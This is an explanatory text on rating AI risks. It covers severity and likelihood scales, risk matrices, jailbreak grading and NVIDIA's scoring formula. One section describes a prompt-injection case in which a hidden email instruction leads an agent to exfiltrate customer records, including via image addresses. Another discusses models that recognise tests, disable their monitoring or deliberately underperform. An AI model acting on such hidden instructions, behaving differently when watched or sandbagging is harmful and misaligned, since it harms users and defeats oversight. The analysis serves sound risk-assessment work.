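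HUDERIA also lets a team decide at the outset that a use of AI is incompatible with human rights. The team then doesn't need the rest of the assessment, including the severity rating, because no severity level would make that use acceptable.

### Grading jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an unusual way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI developers, proposed a scheme for grading jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the scheme's criteria are the capabilities gained, their scope, and how easy the jailbreak is to deploy. The scheme is based on CVSS, the scoring system that security specialists use for software flaws.

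Earlier in 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its own draft scheme, limited to jailbreaks useful for cyberattacks. Its criteria overlap with the Forum's:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- **Breadth:** how many different tasks or targets it works on
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to get from the jailbreak to a working attack
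- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The assessor scores each criterion and uses the sum to find a severity level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is zero regardless of the other scores. The assessor can raise the calculated level, for instance when there is no foreseeable fix, but can't lower it.

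Capability gain depends on what else exists at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to the flaw before any other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so a jailbreak that produced the same output would rate zero.

Anthropic's severity scale mixes severity with likelihood. Two of its criteria, ease of weaponization and discoverability, mostly affect whether and how soon an attack happens, not how much damage it does. An assessor who used a jailbreak's level as the severity rating in a matrix and then rated likelihood separately would count those two criteria twice. The scale also includes no estimate of deaths or financial losses. A jailbreak is a hazard, and its level is useful evidence for a scenario, but the assessor still has to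 work out what an attacker would do with the jailbreak.

### The worst, the typical or the average outcome

In a hypothetical example, a fault in an AI system that controls part of a power grid has a 90% chance of killing 2 people when it occurs, a 9% chance of killing 50 and a 1% chance of killing 5,000. The typical outcome is level 1 on the workbook's scale. The average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.09 × 50 + 0.01 × 5,000, or about 56 deaths, which is level 2. The worst outcome is level 3.

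If assessors rate every scenario by its worst imaginable outcome, most scenarios end up at the top of the scale and the ratings no longer distinguish between them. With enough imagination, an assessor can connect almost any widely used system to thousands of deaths. Rating the worst outcome is the more cautious approach, though, and the Australian Government's *Inherent risk assessment* leans towards it, telling public servants to choose the higher rating where they are uncertain or disagree.

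A rating of the typical outcome is the easiest to check, because an assessor can compare it with records of real incidents. But here, as with the hospital's faulty update, it leaves out the rarest outcome, which accounts for 50 of the 56 expected deaths.

The average weights every outcome by its probability. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, suggests that risk tiers could classify systems by their expected harm. One objection is that an assessor can't calculate an average without the probabilities of the outcomes, and many people use levels because they don't have these. Another is that the average may describe something that never happens. No version of the fault kills 56 people, and hospitals that prepared for 56 casualties would have far too few beds if a severe version occurred.

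So a bad case suits emergency planning, as in the British register, and the average suits a decision about release. Rating the whole range of outcomes is better than choosing between the two. MIT FutureTech, a research group, did this by having experts spread 100 points over five severity levels for each risk. On the workbook's scale, the grid fault would get 90 points at level 1, 9 at level 2 and 1 at level 3. This takes no more knowledge than calculating an average, and it preserves the spread of outcomes, which an average loses.

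### Deaths, money and rights on one scale

The case for a single scale is that people have to compare unlike harms anyway. A company with one safety team has to choose between working on a fault that could kill someone and one that could ruin a thousand customers. If the company writes down how it weighs these harms against each other, critics can see the weighting and dispute it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of experts, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of "catastrophic" harm. Putting two harms at the same level treats them as roughly equal, so these figures imply a rate of $100,000 per death, though they are only examples and may not have been meant to put a price on a life. The workbook's usual rate is $10 million per death. A financial crash that cost $1 trillion and killed nobody would equal 10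 million deaths at the survey's rate and 100,000 at the workbook's.

The severity of a financial loss depends on how it is spread, even when the total is the same. Ten million people who lose a dollar each will hardly notice, while a thousand people who lose $10,000 each may lose all their savings, though both losses total $10 million. There is a deeper objection to putting a price on rights. Many people believe it is wrong to imprison an innocent person however much money it saves. On that view, a right limits what anyone may do in pursuit of good results, and anyone who puts a price on it misunderstands what it is.

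A table that gives each kind of harm its own row still implies a rate of exchange between them if the rows share a set of levels, as in the Australian table, even though it doesn't state the rate in numbers. To avoid this, an assessor has to report each kind of harm separately and leave the comparison to whoever makes the decision. That person will then compare them privately, which may be worse. A sensible compromise is to use the common scale for deaths and money, report the separate ratings next to the highest one, and assess serious violations of rights separately.

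### Extinction

The top level of a severity scale usually has no upper limit. In the American military standard, it starts at a single death. In the workbook, it starts at 500 million deaths, so a war that kills one person in sixteen gets the same rating as human extinction. The workbook's top level also includes outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control to an AI system.

This is less of a defect than it seems if only people now alive count. There are a little over 8 billion of them, so the highest possible death toll in level 6 is about 16 times the lowest, a much narrower range than level 5 covers. An assessor who has found a realistic chance of 500 million deaths also already has enough reason to stop a release.

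The opposing argument is that extinction is a different kind of loss. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that killed 99% of people, and a war that killed everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. Others reply that people who never exist aren't harmed by it. Under the workbook's formula, if level 6 had an upper end, it would be about 117 billion deaths, some fourteen times the number of people alive. Extinction could therefore go above level 6 only if the assessor counted future people.

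If the assessor counts future lives, and there could be trillions of them, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction outweighs nearly everything else, so the assessor's least reliable probabilities determine every comparison. Leaving future lives out creates a practical problem, because a safeguard that turned a likely extinction into a disaster with a billion deaths would save more than 7 billion lives without changing the severity rating. An assessor can avoid deciding whether to count future lives by keeping the open-ended top level and stating the chance that nobody survives as a separate estimate next to it.

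## Rating how likely the harm is

Before rating likelihood, an assessor has to settle which event the rating refers to, over what period, and with which safeguards in place. The hospital's overdose scenario shows how much depends on this. Suppose the system drafts 60,000 replies a year about children's fever medicine, and one draft in 10,000 contains ten times the right dose. Nurses miss one such error in ten, half the parents who receive the wrong dose follow it, and 30% of the children who take it suffer permanent liver damage. The chance that any one reply leads to an injury is then

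$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.0000015$$

or about one in 670,000. The chance of at least one injury in a year is much higher, because the system has 60,000 opportunities to cause one. If $p$ is the chance per use and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one injury in $n$ uses is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

which here comes to about 8.6%. A board that took the figure for one reply as the risk for the year would underestimate it by a factor of more than 50,000.

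The likelihood rating also depends on which event is being rated. The system makes about six tenfold errors a year, so at least one error is nearly certain, even though an injury is unlikely. If the hospital adds its dose-checking program and the program catches 99% of the errors, the yearly chance of an injury falls to about 0.09%. The hospital needs that figure to decide whether to use the system. The figure without the program is also worth reporting, because it shows how much the risk depends on the program working.

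### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Some likelihoods can be estimated by counting errors. The hospital can put 10,000 test questions to the system and count the wrong doses. If a system makes no errors in $n$ independent tests, its error rate is below roughly $3/n$, with 95% confidence. So 3,000 tests without an error show that the rate is probably below one in 1,000, and the hospital would need about 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000.

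An assessor estimating the chance that someone will use next year's model to shut down a national power grid can only state a degree of belief, which is how strongly the evidence leads them to expect the event, expressed as a probability. They can't estimate it from a frequency, because the event has never happened, the model is new, and the year can't be repeated. Degrees of belief follow the same arithmetic as frequencies, and some are better than others. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 20% of the events they rate at 20% happen. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and nobody will ever collect enough of them for events rated at one in a million.

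For most AI scenarios, an assessor can give only a degree of belief for the whole chain of events, but can often measure how often one of the steps happens. The hospital can slip wrong doses into some drafts and see how many the nurses miss. It can't ethically send wrong doses to parents to see how many follow them, so that number has to be a judgement. One way to improve such judgements is the Delphi technique, which Gipiškis and colleagues list among methods for estimating likelihood. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until they agree or their answers stop changing much, though the result is still a degree of belief.

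### The workbook's nine levels

The workbook for probabilistic risk assessment has nine likelihood levels, numbered from 0 to 8. This table shows each range with one of the workbook's own examples and the actual odds of that example:

| Level | Range | An example in the workbook | Actual odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8** | 1 in 10 to 1 in 1 | Rolling a six | 1 in 6 |
| **7** | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Seven heads in a row | 1 in 128 |
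| **6** | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | A double six three times in a row | 1 in 46,656 |
| **5** | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | A straight flush in poker | About 1 in 72,000 |
| **4** | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Four of a kind in poker | About 1 in 4,200 |
| **3** | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | A royal flush in poker | About 1 in 650,000 |
| **2** | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Twenty heads in a row | About 1 in 1.05 million |
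| **1** | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | A major lottery jackpot | Depends on the lottery |
| **0** | Less than 1 in 1 trillion | A perpetual motion machine | Impossible |

The examples for levels 4 to 7 all belong at other levels. The double sixes example is two levels too high, and the straight flush and four of a kind seem to have been swapped. The examples are meant to help assessors judge unfamiliar odds, but anyone using this table should rely on the ranges instead.

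Most of the examples also give the chance per attempt, such as one roll of a die, but the workbook's instructions are to estimate the probability over the whole assessment period. The hospital's overdose is level 3 when rated per reply and level 7 when rated over a year.

No level covers odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. The odds of winning the jackpot in Powerball, an American lottery, fall into this gap at about 1 in 292 million. An assessor with a one-in-a-billion scenario has to round it up to level 1, which overstates it at least tenfold, or down to the level below, which includes perpetual motion machines. Rounding up is safer. The gap probably matters little, because nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion AI scenario from a one-in-a-trillion one. PRA for AI lists planned changes but doesn't mention the likelihood table among them.

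The width of the top level matters more. Level 8 runs from 10% to 100%, so a harm with a 12% chance gets the same rating as one that is almost certain. If the hospital doubled the number of replies, the yearly chance of an injury would rise to about 16% and the rating would be 8. With fifty times the original number of replies, an injury would be about 99% likely and the rating would still be 8.

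Gipiškis and colleagues give an example of a scale with the opposite weakness. Its lowest level covers everything below 1% and its highest everything above 90%, so it separates a 12% chance from a near-certainty but groups one in 200 with one in a billion. A scale needs fine distinctions among small probabilities to rate catastrophes, and among large ones to rate everyday harms. An assessor who uses the workbook for both can write the estimated percentage next to any rating of 8.

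### Multiplying the steps

The workbook has assessors estimate each step of a scenario and multiply, as in the example of the bank's leak. For deliberate misuse, a simplified version is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

If there is a 60% chance that a model can do something dangerous, a 10% chance that someone misuses that ability if the model has it, and a 5% chance that the misuse causes the harm, the overall chance of the harm is 0.3%, or level 6.

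Every probability after the first must be estimated as if the earlier steps have already happened, which assessors easily forget. The hospital's nurses miss one wrong dose in ten on average. But suppose the system makes most of its errors on long, confusing messages, which tend to arrive at night when one nurse is covering for three. Nurses may then miss three in ten of the system's errors. This would raise the yearly chance of an injury from 8.6% to about 24%, and the rating would move up to level 8.

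Long chains make this mistake worse. An assessor who lists ten steps and gives each a 50% chance gets an overall probability of about one in a thousand, however dangerous the system is. Later steps usually become more likely once the earlier ones have happened, because an attacker who has got through six barriers is evidently skilled and may well get through the seventh.

An assessor who has only a level for each step can still multiply the ends of the ranges. Level 7 runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, so two steps at level 7 give a result between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, which covers levels 5 and 6. Three such steps give a result between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000, which covers three levels.

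### The easiest route and the hardest step

If the steps have only ordinal ratings such as "moderate", the assessor can use the highest or lowest rating instead of multiplying. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to rate attacks on AI agents, systems that act through tools such as email and databases.

The assessor starts from a harm, such as the theft of customer records, and draws an attack tree. The objectives that an attacker has to achieve go below the harm, and the alternative routes to each objective go below that objective. The assessor rates each route as low, moderate or high on how well the attacker's skill matches what the route requires, and on how likely the route is to succeed against the existing safeguards. The assessor then uses a table to combine the two ratings into one likelihood for the route. Each objective gets the highest likelihood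 among its routes, because an attacker will choose the easiest one. The scenario gets the lowest likelihood among its objectives, because the attacker has to achieve all of them.

Van hamme and colleagues demonstrate the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in an imagined one-person company that runs a booking website. The agent reads customers' emails and can search the company's database. A malicious customer sends an email with hidden instructions to find other customers' records and pass them on. The attacker has to make the agent obey and then get the data out. With the default settings, both objectives get a high likelihood rating.

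Suppose the owner now runs the agent's commands in a sealed environment with no network access. This stops the commands from sending data out, but the agent can still email the data or put it in the web address of an image that the owner's messaging app loads automatically, so the rating stays high. It falls to low once the owner also restricts whom the agent can email and removes these image addresses from its replies, even though the agent is still as easy to fool.

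MATRA also covers accidents. In one example, the owner asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, but the agent writes a database command that omits the condition "unpaid" and so cancels paid bookings too. There is no attacker whose skill the assessor could rate, so the assessor rates how likely the mistake is. Van hamme and colleagues rate it moderate. They rate the chance that the agent can carry out the faulty command as high, because nothing stops it from changing the database. The overall likelihood of the scenario is therefore moderate.

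Numbers show what the lowest-step rule leaves out. If an attack needs three independent steps and each has a 30% chance, the chance of all three is

$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.027$$

or 2.7%. The lowest-step rule gives 30%, which is eleven times too high. The lowest step is only an upper bound, because all the steps together can't happen more often than the rarest of them:

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) \le \min\{P(A),\, P(B),\, P(C)\}$$

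The true figure reaches 30% only if the other two steps always happen when the rarest one does, for example when a single stolen password opens three systems. It can be below 2.7% if success at one step makes another less likely.

Taking the easiest route has the opposite fault, because it can underestimate the likelihood. Suppose an objective has three independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success. An attacker who can try only one succeeds 30% of the time, as the rule implies, but an attacker who can try all three succeeds about 66% of the time. If an attack has two independent objectives with three such routes each, the chance of achieving both is about 43%, but MATRA's rules applied to these numbers give 30%. With one route each, the chance is 9% and the rules still give 30%. The result can therefore be too high or too low, depending on the shape of the tree. Van hamme and colleagues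 acknowledge that they may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact, and recommend considering all feasible routes as well as the easiest one.

Adding safeguards to any step except the hardest also doesn't change the lowest-step rule's estimate. If three independent steps have chances of 60%, 60% and 10%, a safeguard that halves one of the 60% chances also halves the overall chance, from 3.6% to 1.8%, but the rule gives 10% both before and after. A company that relied on the rule alone would have little reason to add a second layer of defence.

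### What readers understand by "very unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, uses "very unlikely" to mean a probability below 10% and "very likely" to mean one above 90%. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a survey, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, that tested whether the public understands these terms. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the intended probabilities. In every sample, their estimates were much closer to 50% than the panel meant them to be. The estimates were closer to the official meanings when the sentences included the numbers beside the words.

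Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with 924 people and sentences from American intelligence reports, where "very unlikely" means 5–20%. Each participant gave a lowest and a highest probability for a phrase, and the researchers measured how far this range overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only the words, 39% for those who could click a link to a table of definitions, and 66% for those who saw the numbers in brackets after the phrase. Fewer than half of those with the link opened the table. An AI company that defines its likelihood words in an appendix should expect most readers to miss the definitions. The likelihood words in Anthropic's risk reports have the same problem.

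Ordinary usage of likelihood words also differs greatly from the scales that engineers use. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools results from earlier research and puts the average reading of "very unlikely" at about 12%. On the workbook's scale, 12% is in the top likelihood level. Two assessors who agree on that figure could therefore record it as "very unlikely" and as 8 out of 8.

Averages hide how much people, including experts, differ in what they mean by a likelihood word. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when it described someone triggering an avalanche. One took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would slide. This may be because even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche seems high to someone deciding whether to cross the slope. Wintle and colleagues cite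 other research showing that the severity of an outcome affects how people read the words for its probability. When people rate severity and likelihood separately, they may therefore give a frightening harm a stronger likelihood word because it is frightening, so its severity counts twice in the matrix.

Assessors who ask a language model to help with the ratings have the same problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared the numbers that different models attach to such words and found the most variation for "possible", which people also interpret in very different ways. "Possible" is the middle level on the hospital's scale. The hospital could easily fix this by writing "possible (1–10% in the first year)" wherever the word appears.

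### Attackers who adapt

Records of past attacks are a weaker guide to likelihood than records of past mistakes, because an attacker can choose a method after seeing the defences.

Suppose the bank adds a filter for hidden instructions, and it stops 99% of known attacks in a test. An attacker who sends 500 complaints, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts wouldn't be independent. All 500 might fail if they were versions of one trick that the filter recognises, while an attacker who learned from each failure would do better than this calculation suggests. The bank needs to rate the chance that a persistent attacker gets through within the year, and the filter's success rate against old attacks is weak evidence of that. Paying skilled people to break the filter, and giving them time to change their methods, would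 be a better test.

The likelihood of a leak also depends on how many people attempt an attack. In MATRA, the assessor discards attackers who have no credible motive or means of access, then rates how likely the remaining ones are to succeed. That rating is closer to the chance that an attempted attack works than to the chance of a leak within a year. To get a yearly figure, the bank would also have to estimate how many people will try, and that number can change quickly. If someone publishes a working attack, many others may copy it, and if the bank's defences are good, some attackers may go to a different bank.

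### Tests that the model recognises

The formula for clean tests, $3/n$, assumes that the tests resemble real use, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests to see whether an agent will ever disable its own monitoring, and it never does. By the formula, the rate is probably below one in 1,000. But if the agent recognised 90% of the tests and would behave well in any test it recognised, only the other 300 are informative, and they show only that the rate is probably below one in 100. If it recognised all of them, the tests put no limit on how often it would disable its monitoring in real use.

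The correction is hard to apply because the developer doesn't know which tests the agent recognised. Some models mention their suspicions in their written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. The problem is probably smaller for the hospital's dose errors, where the model is trying to get the dose right whether or not it suspects a test, than for scenarios where a model would have a reason to hide its behaviour.

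Tests of ability can mislead in the same way. If a model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous skills, the assessor may set $P(\text{capability})$ too low, which makes any likelihood calculated from it too low as well. More realistic tests help, as do records from actual use, but the developer gets those records only after release. Until then, an assessor who suspects that a model recognised many of the tests should give the clean results less weight and choose a higher likelihood level than the count alone would support.

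## Combining the two ratings in a risk matrix

Once an assessor has rated a scenario's severity and likelihood, they need a rule for combining the two ratings into a risk level. Some organisations number the categories and multiply the numbers. Others look up the two ratings in a prepared table, as the hospital does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some AI developers include basic risk matrices in their safety frameworks.

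### Multiplying category numbers

With five categories on each scale, multiplication produces this grid:

| | Likelihood 1 | Likelihood 2 | Likelihood 3 | Likelihood 4 | Likelihood 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity 5** | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| **Severity 4** | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| **Severity 3** | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| **Severity 2** | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| **Severity 1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

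Multiplying two ratings from 1 to 5 can produce only 14 of the numbers from 1 to 25, and most cells in the matrix have low scores. Six of the 25 cells score above 12, so a 12 ranks higher than its place near the middle of the range suggests.

Multiplying severity by likelihood gives a score of 5 to both a near-certain harm of the mildest kind (1 × 5) and a very unlikely harm of the worst kind (5 × 1), whatever the categories mean. The tie may be reasonable if the mildest harm is a wasted phone call, the worst is a death, and "very unlikely" means one in a million. But if the worst category were redefined as ten thousand deaths, the scores would still tie, even though that harm would be ten thousand times larger.

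Multiplying severity by likelihood ranks risks correctly by expected harm if each rating is proportional to the quantity it represents. Severity 5 would then be five times as bad as severity 1, and likelihood 5 would be five times as probable as likelihood 1. Few real scales work like this. On the workbook's scale, severity 5 starts at 3.5 million times as many deaths as severity 1.

Even the starting number of the scales can change the ranking. In the grid, a scenario with severity 5 and likelihood 1 scores 5, so it ranks above one with severity 2 and likelihood 2, which scores 4. If the categories run from 0 to 4 instead of from 1 to 5, the same two scenarios score 0 (4 × 0) and 1 (1 × 1), so the order reverses. The workbook numbers its likelihood levels from 0 but doesn't multiply them.

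Multiplying the severity and likelihood ratings is attractive because nobody has to fill in 25 matrix cells or defend any of them. A company that always uses the same numbers will also rank risks consistently, though the ranking can still be wrong.

### Adding on logarithmic scales

Suppose instead that each step up the severity scale multiplies the harm by $a$, and each step up the likelihood scale multiplies the probability by $b$. A scenario with severity level $s$ and likelihood level $l$ then has harm $h = h_0a^s$ and probability $p = p_0b^l$, where $h_0$ and $p_0$ are constants. The logarithm of its expected harm is

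$$\log(ph) = \log(p_0h_0) + s\log a + l\log b$$

The term $\log(p_0h_0)$ is the same for every scenario, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If both scales use the same step, $\log a$ and $\log b$ are equal, and the scenario with the larger $s + l$ has the larger expected harm.

If each step on both scales is a tenfold increase, a scenario with severity 5 and likelihood 1 has the same expected harm as one with severity 3 and likelihood 3, because its harm is 100 times larger and its probability 100 times smaller. Adding the category numbers gives 6 for both scenarios, but multiplying them gives 5 for the first and 9 for the second. Multiplication on a logarithmic scale therefore gives scenarios with two middling ratings a higher score than scenarios with one high and one low rating, even when the expected harm is the same. The AI catastrophes that people worry about most usually have very high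 severity and low likelihood, so multiplication tends to underrate them.

The two scales can use different step sizes, provided each scale's step size is constant. If each severity step is a hundredfold increase and each likelihood step is a tenfold increase, one severity step equals two likelihood steps, so $2s + l$ ranks the risks correctly.

Weights like these don't help when the steps vary within one scale, as they do on the American military's likelihood scale of 2000, where a single step is a thousandfold jump. An assessor could add the logarithms of the actual probabilities and harms instead of the category numbers, but anyone who has those figures might as well multiply them. A lookup table is more practical, because whoever fills it in can allow for each step separately.

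### The workbook's 54 cells

The workbook for probabilistic risk assessment uses a lookup table. Wisakanto and colleagues assign a risk level from 0 to 9 to each pair of its six severity levels and nine likelihood levels:

| Likelihood (at least) | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Severity 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8** (1 in 10) | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
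| **7** (1 in 100) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| **6** (1 in 1,000) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| **5** (1 in 10,000) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| **4** (1 in 100,000) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| **3** (1 in 1 million) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| **2** (1 in 10 million) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| **1** (1 in 100 million) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| **0** (below 1 in 1 trillion) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

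The hospital's overdose scenario falls below severity 1, so this table doesn't cover it. But suppose one in ten of the injured children would die. The chance of at least one death in a year is then about 0.9%, which is likelihood 6. With severity 1, the risk level is 3. The dose-checking program cuts the chance to about 0.009%, or likelihood 4, and the risk level falls to 1.

If the bank instead has a 0.5% chance of a leak that costs its customers $500 million, the severity is 2 and the likelihood is again 6, so the risk level is 4.

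In a third scenario, someone uses an AI model to design a pathogen that kills 500 million people, and the assessor puts the chance of this within a year at one in 2 million. The scenario has a severity of 6 and a likelihood of 2, so its risk level is 6.

The bank's ratings are 2 and 6, and the pathogen's are 6 and 2. Multiplying the ratings would give both scenarios 12, and adding them would give both 8. But the bank's expected loss is $2.5 million, equivalent to a quarter of a death at the workbook's usual rate, while the pathogen's is 250 deaths, a thousand times as much.

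The appendix that contains the table gives no formula for it, but adding the severity and likelihood ratings, subtracting 4, and limiting the result to between 0 and 9 gives the published level in 37 of the 54 cells. In 13 others, the published level is higher by up to 3, and all 13 combine a severity of at least 3 with a likelihood between 1 and 5. For example, the formula gives severity 6 with likelihood 1 a level of 3, but the table gives it 6. In the remaining four cells, the published level is lower than the formula's result. Two of these are for small, likely harms, and the other two are in the bottom row.

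At first sight, then, the table gives extra weight to severe but unlikely harms. Most of this weight turns out to be a correction for the severity scale, whose steps widen towards the top. Multiplying the lowest death toll by the lowest probability in each cell shows this:

| Risk level | Expected deaths at the bottom of its cells |
|---|---|
| **4** | 0.01 to 0.4 |
| **5** | 0.2 to 4 |
| **6** | 5 to 350 |
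| **7** | 70 to 5,000 |

The ranges overlap only a little, and across the table, each level represents roughly twenty times as many expected deaths as the level below. The table therefore comes much closer to ranking scenarios by expected deaths than simple addition would. Because the ranges overlap and the cells are wide, the smaller of two risks can still receive the higher level.

Because of the correction, safeguards affect the risk level differently in different severity columns. Cutting the likelihood tenfold nearly always lowers the risk level by one at severity 3, but does so less than half the time at severity 6. A developer could make a global catastrophe ten times less likely and still report the same risk level as before.

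The gap between the workbook's two lowest likelihood levels causes a larger problem. If an assessor estimates the probability of a global catastrophe at one in a billion, the risk level is 6 if the assessor rounds up and 0 if the assessor rounds down. The gap hardly matters for small harms, whose risk level is 0 either way.

A risk level also doesn't show which pair of ratings produced it. Level 6 occurs in six cells, ranging from a 1–10% chance of a harm with at least 700 deaths to a less than one in 10 million chance of a global catastrophe. The company can test for the more likely harm but probably not for the catastrophe, so the two call for different responses. The workbook therefore also produces what Wisakanto and colleagues call a tallied risk matrix, which counts the scenarios at each pair of ratings.

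### NVIDIA's score from 1 to 64

NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips used for AI, both multiplies and adds. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe the company's method in a version that applies from August 2025. The score for each hazard is

$$\text{Risk} = \text{frequency} \times (\text{duration} + \text{speed of onset}) \times (\text{detectability} + \text{predictability})$$

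and the assessor picks the ratings from this list:

| Rating | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequency** | Very low probability: 1 | Low: 2, medium: 3 | High: 4 |
| **Duration** | Transient: 0.5 | Intermittent: 1 | Permanent: 2 |
| **Speed of onset** | Gradual: 0.5 | Rapid: 1 | Instantaneous: 2 |
| **Detectability** | Easily detectable: 0.5 | Hard to detect: 1 | Latent fault: 2 |
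| **Predictability** | Localized: 0.5 | Uniform: 1 | Random: 2 |

Each bracket is between 1 and 4, so the score ranges from 1 to 64 (4 × 4 × 4).

NVIDIA calls the sum of duration and speed of onset "severity", but neither rating measures the amount of harm. A fault that instantly and permanently erases either one person's photographs or a country's land records gets a severity of 4. If their other ratings match, the two hazards get the same score. This is a serious omission in a method meant to cover weapons of mass destruction, which Simkin and colleagues list among the hazards for frontier models.

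Counting detectability makes more sense, because people can often stop a harm they notice early. Engineers have done something similar for decades with the "risk priority number", which multiplies ratings from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. In 2019, a joint handbook of the American and German car industries replaced this number with a lookup table.

Simkin and colleagues illustrate NVIDIA's method with a template for a disinformation hazard, which scores 49 before safeguards and 5 afterwards. The published points can't produce 49, since the nearest possible scores are 48 and 64. The template may use an earlier set of points in which the middle rating for duration and the other three-way choices was worth 1.5 instead of 1, since 4 × 3.5 × 3.5 would then give exactly 49.

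The three safeguards in the template can lower a hazard's score from 48 to 5. Suppose the disinformation has a high probability (4), is permanent and instantaneous (2 + 2), and is latent and uniform (2 + 1). Its score is 4 × 4 × 3 = 48. Blocking harmful prompts makes the probability very low (1). Limiting how many requests each user can make changes the onset from instantaneous to gradual (0.5). An invisible watermark in the model's output changes the disinformation from latent to hard to detect (1). The new score is 1 × 2.5 × 2 = 5.

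This breakdown helps engineers because it links each safeguard to what it is supposed to change. But a fall from 48 to 5 doesn't mean that the risk has fallen by about 90%, because the frequency categories have no numerical ranges. A move from "high" to "very low" divides the score by four whether the filter has made the hazard a hundred or a million times rarer.

Simkin and colleagues argue that the exact size of an individual risk offers little insight, because people perceive risk differently, and that comparing risks across models is far more valuable. But these comparisons also depend on how many points each rating gets. A permanent hazard with a gradual onset gets a severity of 2.5, and an intermittent hazard with a rapid onset gets 2. If the middle ratings were worth 1.5 points each, the intermittent hazard would get 3 and be rated more severe than the permanent one.

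SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, also examined the method in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies. The researchers gave NVIDIA credit for breaking severity down and adding observability, but found it unclear how the company rates each component. Two NVIDIA teams could apply the formula correctly and still get different scores because one considers a hazard "rapid" and the other "instantaneous".

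### Who decides where the levels change

Many matrices colour their cells green, yellow and red. *Reproducing a Security Risk Assessment Using Computer Aided Design* (2025) describes TRADES, a software tool in which the user chooses a colour for each pair of likelihood and impact to show "risk intolerance". In the security assessment that the researchers reproduced with TRADES, one of the scenarios falls outside the red zone. A user could move it into the red zone by recolouring its cell, without learning anything new about attackers or defences.

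The hospital's table works the same way. It rates a severe but unlikely harm "medium", and the board could change this to "high" at any time. The estimate that the dose-checking program reduces the yearly chance of an injury to 0.09% could be wrong, and the hospital could discover this by testing the program. But no test could show whether that chance of injuring a child is acceptable. That depends on how much good the system does, what the alternatives are, and whether the parents have any say.

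People also disagree about how to weigh one large disaster against many small accidents. Dutch guidelines for sites that handle dangerous chemicals accept an accident with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years, but one with 100 or more deaths only once in 10 million years. An accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare. On logarithmic scales with tenfold steps, this means counting severity twice, or $2s + l$. A neutral attitude to large disasters would give the same formula if the severity steps were a hundredfold, so someone who sees only the finished table can't tell whether it reflects an aversion to large disasters or just wide severity steps. The workbook's table also makes a value judgement, though a defensible one. It roughly follows expected deaths, so it treats one disaster with 1,000 deaths as about as bad as 1,000 accidents with one death each.

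A company can use facts to inform the decision, for example by comparing its risk with the risks people already accept from aircraft or nuclear power stations. Stelling and colleagues think companies should justify any significant departure from such norms. But those norms also rest on judgement, often about technologies with very different benefits.

Wisakanto and colleagues leave this decision to others. Their table has numbers but no colours, and they expect decision-makers to consider the levels alongside other evidence and separate acceptance criteria. Leaving the decision to others seems right, because the people who know most about how a model fails have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept.

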